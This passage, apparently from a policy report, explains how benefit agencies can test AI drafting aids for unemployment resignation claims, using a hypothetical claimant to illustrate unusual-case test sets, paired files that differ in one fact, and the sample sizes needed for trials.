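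Magesh and colleagues suggest several reasons why the unaided group did so well. The participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they were in a study. If the researchers had compared the aided group with old files instead, they would have credited the tool with improvements that came from these conditions. The tool might therefore help more in an office full of new staff during a surge in claims, but the researchers did not test it there.

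They also found little sign of over-reliance. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time, discarded almost all of it only 1 percent of the time, and edited it the rest of the time. Reviewers preferred the aided drafts to those the tool wrote alone, which is evidence that these adjudicators improved what the tool gave them.

The trial does not show that adjudicators would have noticed a missing question, because the researchers did not plant faulty drafts or mark in advance which questions each claim needed. An adjudicator could improve the wording of all four questions about Ms R's shifts without noticing that none of them is about safety. Because the claims were old, nobody answered the new questions, so the trial cannot show whether the answers would have revealed a decisive fact. The researchers also did not measure final decisions or appeals.

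### Less variation between adjudicators

The tool may have made the adjudicators' work more alike. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to the ones these two wrote without the tool. When the two used it, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers no longer preferred the others' drafts. Five other adjudicators, who said the tool helped less often, showed no clear change in quality.

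This evidence is thin because it comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. It also concerns the quality of questions, and nobody checked whether the adjudicators would have decided the claims more similarly. But the possibility deserves attention because agencies expect consistency to be one of the main benefits of drafting aids.

Consistency among adjudicators can help or harm an unusual claimant. Suppose Ms R has not yet mentioned the danger, and four of an agency's ten adjudicators would ask whether anything at work was unsafe. Whether she is paid then depends largely on which adjudicator handles her case, which is unfair. If the agency introduces a tool that always suggests asking about safety, all ten ask and she qualifies. If the tool instead suggests only questions about notice, shifts and pay, and the four adjudicators stop adding their own,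 nobody asks about safety and she always loses.

If p is the share of adjudicators who ask the question, the variance between them is p(1 − p). It is 0.24 when four in ten ask, and zero when either all or none do. An agency that measured only variation therefore could not tell the good result from the bad one.

The bad result also removes a warning sign. When some adjudicators pay people like Ms R and others refuse them, a supervisor may notice the difference and look into why. If they all refuse, nobody has a reason to investigate, and the agency may well take the agreement as evidence that the refusals are right.

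Research on models that grade written work raises the same difficulty. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) offers two explanations for why some models agreed with human graders more consistently than the humans agreed with each other. The models may be better at identifying the correct answer, or they may be ignoring subtleties and missing edge cases. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left room for judgement, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models came close to the majority reading. If adjudicators disagreed in the same way over whether a customer's death threats count as a danger at work, a drafting aid could lead them all to the narrower reading without anyone deciding that it was correct.

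Agreement is also weaker evidence when people or models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. The effective number of independent graders is roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of graders and ρ the correlation, so those ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders. Nobody has measured this correlation for adjudicators who read the same draft, but they are likely to share some of its mistakes.

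An agency that wants to tell fairer treatment from uniform neglect needs claims whose decisive facts specialists have already identified. Several adjudicators should handle each claim, some with the drafting tool and some without it. The agency can then compare how many in each group asked about the decisive fact and how many reached the correct outcome. If the tool reduced variation because more adjudicators got these claims right, it made treatment fairer, but if variation fell because fewer did, it spread the same mistake.

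A specialist could already answer part of this question from Colorado's records. Each claim in the trial went to both aided and unaided adjudicators, so the specialist could read the original forms, list the exceptions each claim might raise, and count the drafts in which adjudicators pursued them. This would miss facts that left no trace in the forms. To find those, the agency would need answers from real claimants, or appeals in which a claimant revealed something nobody had asked about.

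### How far review protects Ms R

There are good reasons to expect Ms R's adjudicator to do better than the food benefit caseworkers. She specialises in unemployment claims, whereas they have to advise on a dozen or more programmes. She can also read the whole interview and ask Ms R further questions. The Colorado adjudicators improved most of the drafts they received, and the physicians, who had to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, corrected nearly five times as many mistakes as they introduced. Even if the adjudicator's review is unreliable, there is some chance the agency will correct a wrong refusal before sending it to Ms R.

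But the caseworkers and physicians had the relevant facts in front of them in a few lines of text, and didn't have to search a long interview for one sentence the draft ignored. A multiple-choice question also shows the right answer beside the wrong ones, while a refusal that leaves out the missing guard gives the adjudicator nothing to compare it with.

An adjudicator also expects a refusal when someone resigns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions*, found that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not recur among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more careful. An expectation about people who resign differs from an ethnic stereotype, but it could make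 a wrong refusal easier to accept in much the same way.

On this evidence, human review gives Ms R partial protection, and an agency should not assume that it will catch most wrong refusals of people like her. She is probably safest if the adjudicator knows the exception and reads page 31 before opening the draft, and an agency can require adjudicators to work in that order. She is much less safe if the adjudicator starts from a fluent refusal that cites the general rule and has only a few minutes to approve it.

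## Building a test set of unusual cases

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 resignation claims with a drafting aid, and 950 are usual and 50 are unusual. If adjudicators get 2 percent of the usual claims and 40 percent of the unusual ones wrong, they make 39 mistakes, 20 of which affect the 50 unusual claimants. The agency can still truthfully report an accuracy of 96.1 percent.

Averages hide small groups in real records too. The US Department of Labor runs a programme that re-examines a random sample of refused unemployment claims in each state. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 11 percent of refusals for insufficient earnings in 2023 were wrong. But the error rate was 56 percent where the agency had recalculated the claimant's earnings without applying the alternative earnings period that most states allow. Those cases made up 7 percent of the refusals and more than a third of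 the wrong ones. Agencies probably recalculate when someone has noticed a problem, so a higher error rate is to be expected, but an official who saw only the 11 percent would not know that errors were concentrated in these cases.

### How many unusual cases a test needs

The Home Office's specialists checked 203 files after the rollout. A random sample of that size would contain about ten of the unusual claims in the example. Even if all ten passed, the true failure rate for unusual claimants could be as high as 26 percent. This is a one-sided 95 percent limit, meaning that at that failure rate, ten passes in a row would still happen one time in 20. For n cases with no failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

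| Unusual cases tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the true failure rate were 40 percent, a test of ten cases would almost certainly include at least one failure, but it would be too small to measure the rate precisely. If four of the ten failed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. With one failure in 60 cases, the upper limit is 7.7 percent. If unusual claims make up 5 percent of the total, an agency would have to read about 1,200 randomly sampled files to find 60 of them.

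Running the same file again does not add a claimant, so an agency that ran ten files six times each would have 60 results but only ten claimants. Simpson and colleagues applied this kind of upper limit to seven spacecraft scenarios that a model failed ten times each, and calculated that the model's chance of success on a run was at most 4.19 percent. That limit applies to those seven scenarios, not to spacecraft crews in general.

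### Where to find unusual cases

An agency can look for unusual claims in four places, and each leaves some people out.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rare attributes | A claimant with an occupation that few others share | Facts that appear only in an interview, such as Ms R's missing guard |
| Rare combinations | A worker with asthma whose employer moved her to a dusty workshop | Combinations involving a fact that no database field records |
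| Exceptions in the rules | Every listed ground for leaving, including some that nobody has used for years | Situations the drafters did not foresee, such as a customer's death threats |
| Decisions overturned on appeal | Real people whom the agency wrongly refused | People who never appealed |

Rare attributes are the easiest to search for, but many of them don't matter. For example, a lighthouse keeper who resigns out of boredom has a rare job but an ordinary claim. Searching for combinations of attributes finds more relevant cases, but also far more irrelevant ones. Twenty yes-or-no fields produce 190 pairs of fields and over a million complete combinations, so the agency needs a way to pick out the ones that can change an outcome.

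A test set can be built from the eligibility rules. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) wrote a short program for each of 82 benefits and other opportunities in New York City. They arranged each program so that two households triggered the same lines of code only if they qualified, or failed to qualify, for the same reasons. They generated 10,000 random households and repeatedly picked the one that added the most lines not yet covered. Fifty-six households were enough to cover every route through the programs that the 10,000 had taken.

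This is an efficient way to test listed exceptions and their interactions. It cannot find a route that none of the random households took. It also works poorly for a criterion such as "danger at work", which no programmer can reduce to a complete list. An agency would still need specialists to think of dangers that the guidance omits.

Appeal decisions are a source of unusual cases that nobody would think to invent. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, took 50 food-benefit cases from California's public register of hearing decisions. The original files were not available, so they reconstructed the agency's explanation, its decision and the claimant's facts from the published text. In a published decision, a judge has already sorted out which facts matter, so a tester who gave a drafting aid the judge's account of Ms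 R's case would not learn whether it could find page 31.

Appeals also overrepresent people with the confidence, time or help to bring them. Some succeed because of new evidence the first official could not have seen, or because of an ordinary dispute about who was telling the truth. A specialist therefore has to confirm that the original file contained a rare, decisive fact before using an overturned decision to test summaries or drafts.

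The federal re-checks of refused unemployment claims help fill the gap, because investigators select refusals whether or not the claimant appealed, and conduct new interviews. O'Rourke reports that about 57 percent of the refusals over how a job ended involved resignations, and that about 11 percent of those were wrong. In half of all wrong refusals over how a job ended, the agency had identified the issue but acted on it incorrectly, so those files are good for testing draft decisions. In another fifth, the agency's normal procedure could not have detected the mistake, so those files are better for testing suggested questions.

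One state's sample for one year is small, so a state may need to pool several years of records. California's contained 136 refusals over how a job ended, roughly 78 of them involving resignations, and only some of the wrong ones would depend on a rare fact. The programme is continuing, since the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* gives states instructions for completing their 2025 samples.

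Anyone using such records should look for unusual individual cases as well as frequent errors. Gosciak and colleagues based their food-benefit question set on types of error that occurred more than 200 times. That filter is sensible for testing general knowledge, but it removes the rarest problems.

### Writing files when real ones are off limits

Asylum interviews and medical records may be too sensitive to give to a tester, and some rare situations have no file. *Recall Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, describes how to build test cases without copying anyone's history. The researchers gathered patterns of failure across users, reduced each to an abstract mechanism, such as a "hidden exception", and wrote a composite person around it.

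Ms R mentioned a qualifying danger once, in everyday words, late in an interview about something else. A specialist could build a new file with the same pattern about a roofer with a cracked harness clip, or a night cashier whose panic button had stopped working, without using anything from Ms R's life.

Invented files tend to be too tidy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends combining questions written by experts with real ones in their original messy phrasing, because a set of only polished questions misses important failures. Writers of test files can copy the length, digressions and transcription errors of real interviews. They should also vary where the decisive fact appears and how plainly the claimant states it.

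A language model can write the pages about shifts and journeys if someone checks them. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests in Southeast Asian languages, researchers generated 19,802 messages with a model and had native speakers check 400 of them. Three people read each of the 400, and a message counted as high quality only if they agreed. Checking a sample is reasonable for thousands of short messages, but a specialist should read all of a few hundred long files, because one stray detail could change the correct outcome.

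As with the paired interviews for testing summaries, each unusual file should be paired with a copy in which one changed fact reverses the outcome. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a guide from a company that makes an app for food-benefit recipients, includes a simple example in which a person with no income and $10,000 in the bank asks whether they qualify for food stamps. The expected answer is no in Texas and yes in California. A tool that always gives the same answer gets one right but fails the pair.

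A harder version of this test reverses a familiar term. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked models to predict hidden contract clauses, and accuracy settled near 60 percent when the clause reversed a legal or market default. Predicting missing text is harder than reading a fact on the page, so the figure is weak evidence about casework, but the technique suits casework testing. A tester can write a file that looks like a standard resignation until one sentence changes the outcome.

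Test files near a legal boundary help identify tools that notice an exception but apply it too freely. In a later set of insurance scenarios, Simpson and colleagues set project values just below, at and just above each threshold. For the files about a danger at work, where the guard on a press is either missing or working, a file with a loose guard could be added.

Invented files can show that a tool fails and help explain why, but they cannot show how many real claimants it will fail. *A Parametric Model for Generating Synthetic Homelessness and Housing Administrative Data* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its artificial records, which reproduce the main trends in real data but may differ in some absolute levels. The paper suggests using them for early work while an agency arranges access to real records, then confirming the results on the real ones.

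### Getting independent answers

At least two specialists should decide each file separately, before seeing any output from the tool. Each should write down the correct outcome, the decisive facts with page numbers, and the rule that connects those facts to the outcome. Simpson and colleagues wrote a justification for each expected answer in their later insurance scenarios before running any system, which made it harder to adjust an answer to suit a result. But the main author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no specialist in that field validated them. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios, and an agency should look for that level of expertise.

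Even an expert's answers need a second reader. One researcher on Toles's team tried 39 of the team's own eligibility questions and got 90 percent right. The team reviewed the wrong answers and found that all of them were human mistakes. Specialists can also favour the usual case. *Generative Gap Filling* describes how legal training draws people toward a standard contract term and away from the one in front of them.

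When two specialists disagree, a third should find out why. If one of them overlooked a page, the answer is still clear and the file stays in the test. If the file is accidentally ambiguous, its writer can fix it. If the law supports two readings, as it might for a customer's threats, the agency should keep the file in a separate group and record both answers. A good draft for such a file would point out the question to the adjudicator instead of settling it silently.

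Discarding every disputed file would make the test too easy. Suppose two specialists agree on 48 of 60 files and a third resolves the other 12. If the tool fails on five of the 48 and six of the 12, its failure rate is 18 percent, but that rate would drop to 10 percent if the agency discarded the disputed files. Propel's *Beyond Average* raises a related concern that confidence scores can reduce disagreement among experts to a single number.

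### Keeping the test files out of the tool

A drafting aid that has had access to a test file, or to the ruling that resolved it, may reproduce the answer even if it can't handle the next unusual claimant. The risk is high when an agency takes test cases from old appeals and the tool searches those same appeals, as Nevada's does.

The agency should choose the test files before the supplier builds or adjusts the tool. It should remove them from the training data, the worked examples and the search database, together with any appeal ruling, letter or summary about the same claim. Changing the names is not enough, because a search can match the facts. Invented files need the same protection, including from staff who might paste one into the tool to try it out.

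*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* recommends fixing the core of a test before each run and not changing it in response to the results. It aims to keep 65 percent of the questions the same between rounds so that testers can compare them. It also withholds the questions from suppliers, who might otherwise tune their products to them. An agency could use the other 35 percent for new rules and newly discovered kinds of claim.

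Keeping the test set secret makes it harder for claimants' representatives to judge whether the test was fair. The agency can publish its selection method, the number of files of each kind, the results and some examples it no longer uses. It could also let an independent specialist inspect the whole set under a duty of confidentiality.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Once a test contains extra unusual claims, its raw failure rate no longer describes the agency's caseload. Suppose the agency tests 100 usual and 100 unusual claims from the opening example and finds two failures among the usual ones and 40 among the unusual ones. The raw rate is 21 percent. To estimate the rate for all claims, the agency multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of the caseload and adds the results:

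0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

The extra unusual claims barely reduce overall precision. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is about 1.4 percentage points for this overall rate, the same as for a random sample of 200. For unusual claimants it falls from about 15 points to 5. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found a similar benefit in a simulation of searching for rare passages about wages. Sampling evenly across ten bands of a model's scores, then reweighting, cut the variance of recall (the share of relevant passages that the tool found) to almost a third.

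Nobody knows which real files are unusual until someone reads them, so an agency has to start with a rough indicator, such as a long interview, a word like "unsafe" or a flag from a second model. Suppose a search flags 100 of 1,000 files, and 30 of those turn out to be unusual. If the agency also reads a random 90 of the other 900 and finds two more, each of the two represents ten files, so the estimated number of unusual files is 30 + 20 = 50. If it had read only the flagged files, it would have missed people like Ms R, who never used the word "unsafe".

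The estimate of 20 is imprecise, because finding one or three files instead of two would have changed it to 10 or 30. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a way to get more from a limited number of checks. The method divides items into groups, samples more heavily the items in each group that seem likely to contain an error, and reweights the results. Every item that could contain an error must have some chance of being selected.

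On a set of handwritten digits that a model misread 1 percent of the time, 100 checks chosen this way gave about a ninth of the mean squared error of a random sample. The method was less reliable when the indicator was poor. On breast cancer data, sampling by the indicator alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better than random. These were classification tasks with definite labels, so an agency should try the method on files it has already checked before relying on it.

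Testers should keep the results of a search designed to provoke failures separate from estimates of the failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs across a defined range of inputs from methods that try to elicit it. If a tester keeps rewriting Ms R's interview until the tool misses the danger on the 50th version, the agency has found a weakness worth fixing, but it cannot report a failure rate of one in 50.

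### A specification for resignation claims

Oregon's figures give an idea of how many real files a state might have. The State of Oregon's *Nonmonetary Determinations Activity* (2026) records 3,215 decisions about people who left work voluntarily in the last quarter of 2025, of which 2,507 (78 percent) were refusals. In the previous quarter there were 3,772 decisions, and 79 percent were refusals. A tool that refused everyone would therefore have agreed with the agency nearly four times in five. At the pace of those two quarters, Oregon makes about 14,000 such decisions a year. A ground that arises in 2 percent of them would provide about 280 files, but one that arises in 1 in 1,000 would provide only about 14, and specialists would have to write the rest.

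Ms R's agency could draw its test files from first decisions on resignation claims made in one calendar year, before the tool arrived. Before anyone selects a file, the agency would define a rare fact or combination of facts as one that occurs in fewer than 2 percent of these claims. The test would contain 300 files.

| Group | Files | Example | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual claims | 60 | She left because she disliked the new shifts | Refuse |
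| Danger that the guidance mentions | 60 | Her press had no guard | Pay |
| Danger that the guidance omits | 60 | A customer repeatedly threatened to kill her | Pay |
| Danger from a combination | 60 | She had asthma and her employer moved her to a dusty workshop | Pay |
| Near misses | 60 | The guard was missing, but she had already resigned to take another job | Refuse |

With 60 files in each group, a group with no failures would have an upper limit of 4.9 percent on its failure rate. The files must describe different situations, because 60 versions of the missing guard would test little more than one. The agency should first use real files from re-checks, appeals and a random sample of refusals, then invent files to fill the gaps. It should report results for real and invented files separately. Before reweighting the results, it should use a random sample of real claims to estimate how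 common each group is.

In each group of danger claims, a third of the files should mention the decisive fact early, a third in the middle and a third near the end. At least half should use the claimant's everyday words instead of the rule's language. Two specialists would spend about 600 hours on the answers if each spent an hour per file. An agency without that much specialist time could begin with 30 files per group and accept an upper limit of 9.5 percent.

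Testing a tool that suggests questions requires a different kind of file, one that does not yet mention the danger. Toles and colleagues gave a language model a hidden profile of each household and had it answer their systems' questions. The agency could do the same with an official playing Ms R. Her application would say only that she resigned, and the official would mention the guard only if a question gave Ms R a reason to.

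## Measuring the pull toward the usual case

Once an agency has a set of unusual cases, it can measure the pull in two stages. First, it runs the drafting aid alone on pairs of files that differ in one fact, and counts the mistakes in each direction. Then it gives files to caseworkers, some with the aid and some without, and compares their decisions. The first stage is easy enough to repeat after every update, but it tests only drafts, so the agency also needs the second stage to measure the aid's effect on decisions.

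A single accuracy score, such as the one Vals AI uses to rank models on food-benefit questions, can't replace either stage because it doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

### Pairs that differ in one decisive fact

As in the test set, each unusual file has a twin in which one changed fact reverses the outcome. In the twin of Ms R's file, for example, the guard on her press is old but works. Everything else stays the same, except for words that no longer make sense, such as her fear of losing a hand. The 180 danger files in the specification for resignation claims would give the agency 180 pairs.

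The closest published example comes from Chinese criminal law. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. Each pair has one version whose facts establish the charge and another with one condition changed so that they don't, for instance because the accused was defending himself. A language model wrote the changed versions and screened out faulty ones. Two law students then independently read each of the 12,564 remaining pairs, and a law professor decided the 12 percent on which they disagreed. The team discarded 1,086 of these pairs, so an agency that uses a model to write the changed versions should expect specialists to reject some even after automatic checks.

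One reason for rejection was a second act in the file that was enough to establish the charge. The same can happen in benefits files. If Ms R had also left because of a locked fire exit, repairing the guard would not change the correct outcome. Edits can also fail by changing several details or by simply asserting the new answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rejected both kinds when it asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical case that would alter the answer, such as doubling a patient's weight in a question about a drug dose. Adding "the press posed a qualifying danger" to Ms R's file would be a faulty edit because it gives the tool the legal conclusion.

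Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,147 of the pairs before any correction. In 624 of them (54 percent), it found the charge established in both versions despite the decisive change. This happened in roughly 37 percent of pairs where the change removed an element of the offence, but in about 90 percent where it added a justification such as self-defence. Ms R's danger resembles a justification because it creates an exception to a rule that would otherwise apply. Leading models are far more capable than Qwen3-8B, so these rates are a poor guide to a tool bought today. The gap between kinds of fact is still a good reason to report results for each exception separately.

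### Changes that should not matter

A tool that changed its answer after any edit could do well on the twins without distinguishing relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The agency therefore also needs control pairs, which differ in a fact that should not affect the answer, such as the colour of the press.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HOLogicBench*, made both decisive and control edits to 250 cases about legal rules and expense policies. Across three model configurations, the models missed 13 to 24 percent of the decisive changes in cases they had first answered correctly. They also switched answers or gave none after 23 to 34 percent of the control edits. When a model is that unsteady, a new answer after a decisive change is only weak evidence that it took account of the changed fact. The models got all three versions of a case right only 38 to 48 percent of the time.

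Control edits should be about as large as the decisive edits. If the agency makes a twin by deleting Ms R's sentence about the guard, it should make a control by deleting a sentence of similar length about her shifts. In a second test, Wang and colleagues similarly shortened some files but left enough evidence to establish the charge, so that a model could not succeed by treating every short file as weak.

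The agency should also move the decisive fact and reword it. Ms R's file might then have five versions.

| Version | Change | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None: she mentions the missing guard on page 31 | Pay |
| Twin | The press has an old but working guard | Refuse |
| Control | The press is green instead of blue | Pay |
| Moved | She mentions the missing guard on page 3 | Pay |
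| Reworded | She says "my machine was unsafe because it had no guard" | Pay |

If the tool pays Ms R only in the reworded version, it can apply the exception but missed the danger as she described it. If it pays her only in the moved version, it probably misses facts that appear late in long files. A person should read each new version, because a moved sentence can refer to something Ms R hasn't yet mentioned.

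The same file can produce different drafts, so the agency should run each version several times, each time in a new session. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which swaps irrelevant facts in real judicial documents, also queries the model separately for each version so that one version doesn't affect the answer to the next.

Another option is to leave the file alone and change the rule. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) held the facts of human rights cases fixed and asked models about two different articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. An unchanged verdict was not always an error, because two articles can lead to the same result. The cleaner test therefore used only cases whose correct answers differed. Ms R's agency could test its tool on her file with an invented version of the rules that has no exception for danger. If the tool still proposed payment, it would be reacting to a sympathetic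 story without applying the rule it received.

### Calculating the pull

The pull is the share of unusual files given the usual outcome, minus the share of usual files given the unusual outcome. Suppose an agency runs 200 pairs of resignation files. The tool refuses 44 of the 200 people it should pay and pays 10 of the 200 it should refuse. The pull is

44/200 − 10/200 = 22% − 5% = 17 percentage points.

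A tool that refused everyone would score 100 points. One that decided at random would score about zero, so a low score doesn't show that a tool is good. The agency should publish both error rates alongside the score.

Because each unusual file has a twin, the agency can also sort the results by pair.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 146 |
| Refused both, so wrong on the unusual version | 44 |
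| Paid both, so wrong on the usual version | 10 |
| Wrong on both versions | 0 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 44 and 10. If the tool leaned neither way, its 54 one-sided mistakes would split roughly evenly, with about 27 on each side. The test divides the square of the difference by the total:

(44 − 10)² / (44 + 10) = 1,156 / 54 ≈ 21.4

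If the tool had no real leaning, a result above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20, and a result as high as 21.4 less than once in 100,000. The 146 pairs that the tool got right don't enter this calculation, but they do affect the precision of the estimated pull, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 24 points. A pair that was wrong on both versions would add one mistake to each side and leave the pull unchanged. Such pairs need a separate count because they suggest that the tool applies the rule backwards.

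If the agency runs every file five times, it can calculate the difference between the two error rates within each pair and average the 200 differences. Using the majority outcome of the five runs instead would hide some of the risk. If the tool refused Ms R in two of the five runs, her file would count as a success, although an agency that ran the tool once would have a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong draft.

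The pull is a comparison of rates, so a supplier could make it look harmless by quoting numbers of mistakes instead. Among 10,000 claims, of which 500 are unusual, this tool would draft about 110 wrong refusals and 475 wrong payments. An unusual claimant would be more than four times as likely as a usual one to get a wrong draft, yet the supplier could truthfully say that most of the tool's mistakes favour claimants.

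### Telling the pull from general strictness

Resignation claims usually end in refusal, so a tool that is strict with everybody would also produce a positive figure. The agency can distinguish strictness from a pull toward the usual case by running pairs from a type of claim that it normally pays. Suppose it pays most people who have been laid off but refuses anyone who turned down a suitable new job. A tool pulled toward the usual case would wrongly pay some of the people who turned down such a job, while a strict tool would wrongly refuse some ordinary laid-off workers.

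Criminal cases raise the same difficulty. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute models' lean toward guilty verdicts to the scarcity of acquittals in the training data and to documents that describe events from the prosecution's side. Only the first reason concerns how common an outcome is. A benefits file could have a similar slant if the employer's account is longer and better written than the worker's, and the agency could test for that by swapping the lengths of the two accounts.

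Whatever causes the pull, an agency that tries to correct it has to measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful awards. Jeong and Lee had the same model play a defence lawyer and challenge its own reasoning at each step. In one comparison, wrongful guilty verdicts fell from 53 to 11 percent of the cases that should have ended in acquittal, but wrongful acquittals rose from 4 to 34 percent of the cases that should have ended in conviction. By the formula above, the pull went from about 49 points to −23. Some people would accept that exchange in criminal law, where a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, but a benefits agency would find it harder to defend paying a third of the people it should refuse.

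### Good results on artificial pairs

A tool can learn to pass paired tests without learning to weigh evidence. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their pairs, it handled new pairs of the same kind almost perfectly. They then tested it on 200 cases from another collection, each in four versions with different amounts of evidence. It gave guilty verdicts in 96.5 percent of the versions with too little evidence, up from 63 percent before the training.

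Jeong and Lee found a similar failure on real cases. A model trained partly on artificial acquittals classified 83 percent of their real acquittals as guilty. The real cases came from South Korea and the training cases from China, which may account for some of the failure. Even so, an agency should ask whether its supplier trained the tool on paired files, and should include real files from appeals and re-checks in the test. When the agency can't write a twin for a real file without making the story implausible, it can report the error rates for real unusual and real usual files separately, and compare them with an ordinary two-group test instead of McNemar's test.

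### Decisive facts in summaries

The agency can run the fact-by-fact check on summaries of the same moved and reworded versions. Suppose 190 of 200 summaries include the missing guard when claimants mention it early, and 150 include it when they mention it late. If the summaries for 45 files include it only in the early version and those for five files only in the late version, McNemar's test gives (45 − 5)²/50 = 32, which is strong evidence that position matters.

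Omissions can pull decisions toward the usual case even if a tool treats both versions of a file alike. Suppose it leaves out the sentence about the guard in 20 percent of summaries, whether the guard is missing or working. A caseworker who relies on those summaries sees an ordinary resignation in both versions and refuses the claim. Refusal is correct when the guard was working, so only the unusual claimants, whose guard was missing, get the wrong outcome. This happens to 20 percent of them, so the pull is 20 points. A supplier therefore can't answer a complaint about omissions by showing that its tool drops all kinds of facts equally often.

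These survival rates describe the text alone and don't show what a caseworker will notice.

### Aided and unaided decisions

The harm a tool does depends on whether caseworkers read the files and correct its drafts, as well as on the size of its pull. If adjudicators responded to drafts as caseworkers in the Los Angeles food-benefit trial did to suggestions on easy questions, they would decide about 27 percent of unusual files wrongly when using a tool that was wrong on 22 percent of them (0.78 × 15% + 0.22 × 70%). The agency has to test its own staff, because they may respond differently.

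Suppose it does so, and that 5 percent of its real claims are unusual.

| Claims | Unaided errors | Aided errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Usual | 8% | 4% | −4 points |
| All, weighted by caseload | 8.6% | 5.2% | −3.4 points |

In 10,000 claims, total mistakes fall from 860 to 520, but the number of unusual claimants who get the wrong outcome rises from 100 to 140.

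The difference between the two changes is 8 − (−4) = 12 points. Where every claim ends in either payment or refusal, this is also the increase in the pull. Unaided caseworkers already had a pull of 20 − 8 = 12 points, and with the tool it doubled to 28 − 4 = 24. The agency should therefore attribute only the increase to the tool.

The 12 points do not measure harm by themselves. If errors had fallen from 20 to 18 percent on unusual claims and from 8 to 4 percent on usual ones, the pull would have risen by two points even though both groups were better off. The agency should look first at the eight-point rise in errors for unusual claimants, then use the 12 points to judge whether the tool affects the two groups differently.

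### How many decisions the trial needs

A small trial could easily miss the rise from 20 to 28 percent. Statisticians usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups of equal size, the number of decisions needed in each is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p is their average. With rates of 0.20 and 0.28, n is about 446. The trial would therefore need 446 aided and 446 unaided decisions on unusual files. If the agency drew claims at random and 5 percent were unusual, it would need nearly 9,000 claims in each group, so in practice it has to add unusual files deliberately.

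The formula treats every decision as independent, but one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other. For example, a careful adjudicator may find the missing guard in file after file. To allow for this, the agency multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of unusual files per caseworker and ρ measures how alike one caseworker's decisions are. If each caseworker handles 20 unusual files and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 870 decisions from 44 caseworkers. If each handles ten, each group needs about 650 decisions but 65 caseworkers. Decisions on the same file also resemble each other, so 870 decisions about the same 20 files would reveal little about unusual claimants in general.

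Detecting the 12-point difference takes fewer decisions because the effect is larger. Before any allowance for caseworkers, the agency would need about 260 decisions in each of four groups, made up of usual and unusual claims, each with and without the tool.

An agency that can't run a trial this large should draw its conclusions carefully. With 100 unusual decisions in each group, an observed rise of eight percentage points in the error rate would have a confidence interval from about −4 to +20. The agency could report "no significant difference" even though its data would be compatible with errors on unusual claims having doubled. A fairer approach is to decide beforehand how large a rise would be unacceptable, and approve the tool only if the whole interval lies below that limit. But to rule out a rise of three points when the true error rate is 20 percent with or without the tool, the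 trial would need about 2,800 unusual decisions in each group, even before the allowance for caseworkers.

### Assigning caseworkers and files

In the Los Angeles trial, Gosciak and colleagues kept each caseworker in one group for the whole test. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues had adjudicators alternate between weeks with and without the tool, because the adjudicators differed so much that comparing separate groups would have required more people than Colorado could spare. Alternating can understate the tool's effects if habits carry over into the weeks without it. An adjudicator who learns from the tool to ask about safety may keep asking in those weeks, which would hide some of the tool's benefit. A bad habit learned from the tool could carry over in the same way and hide some of its harm.

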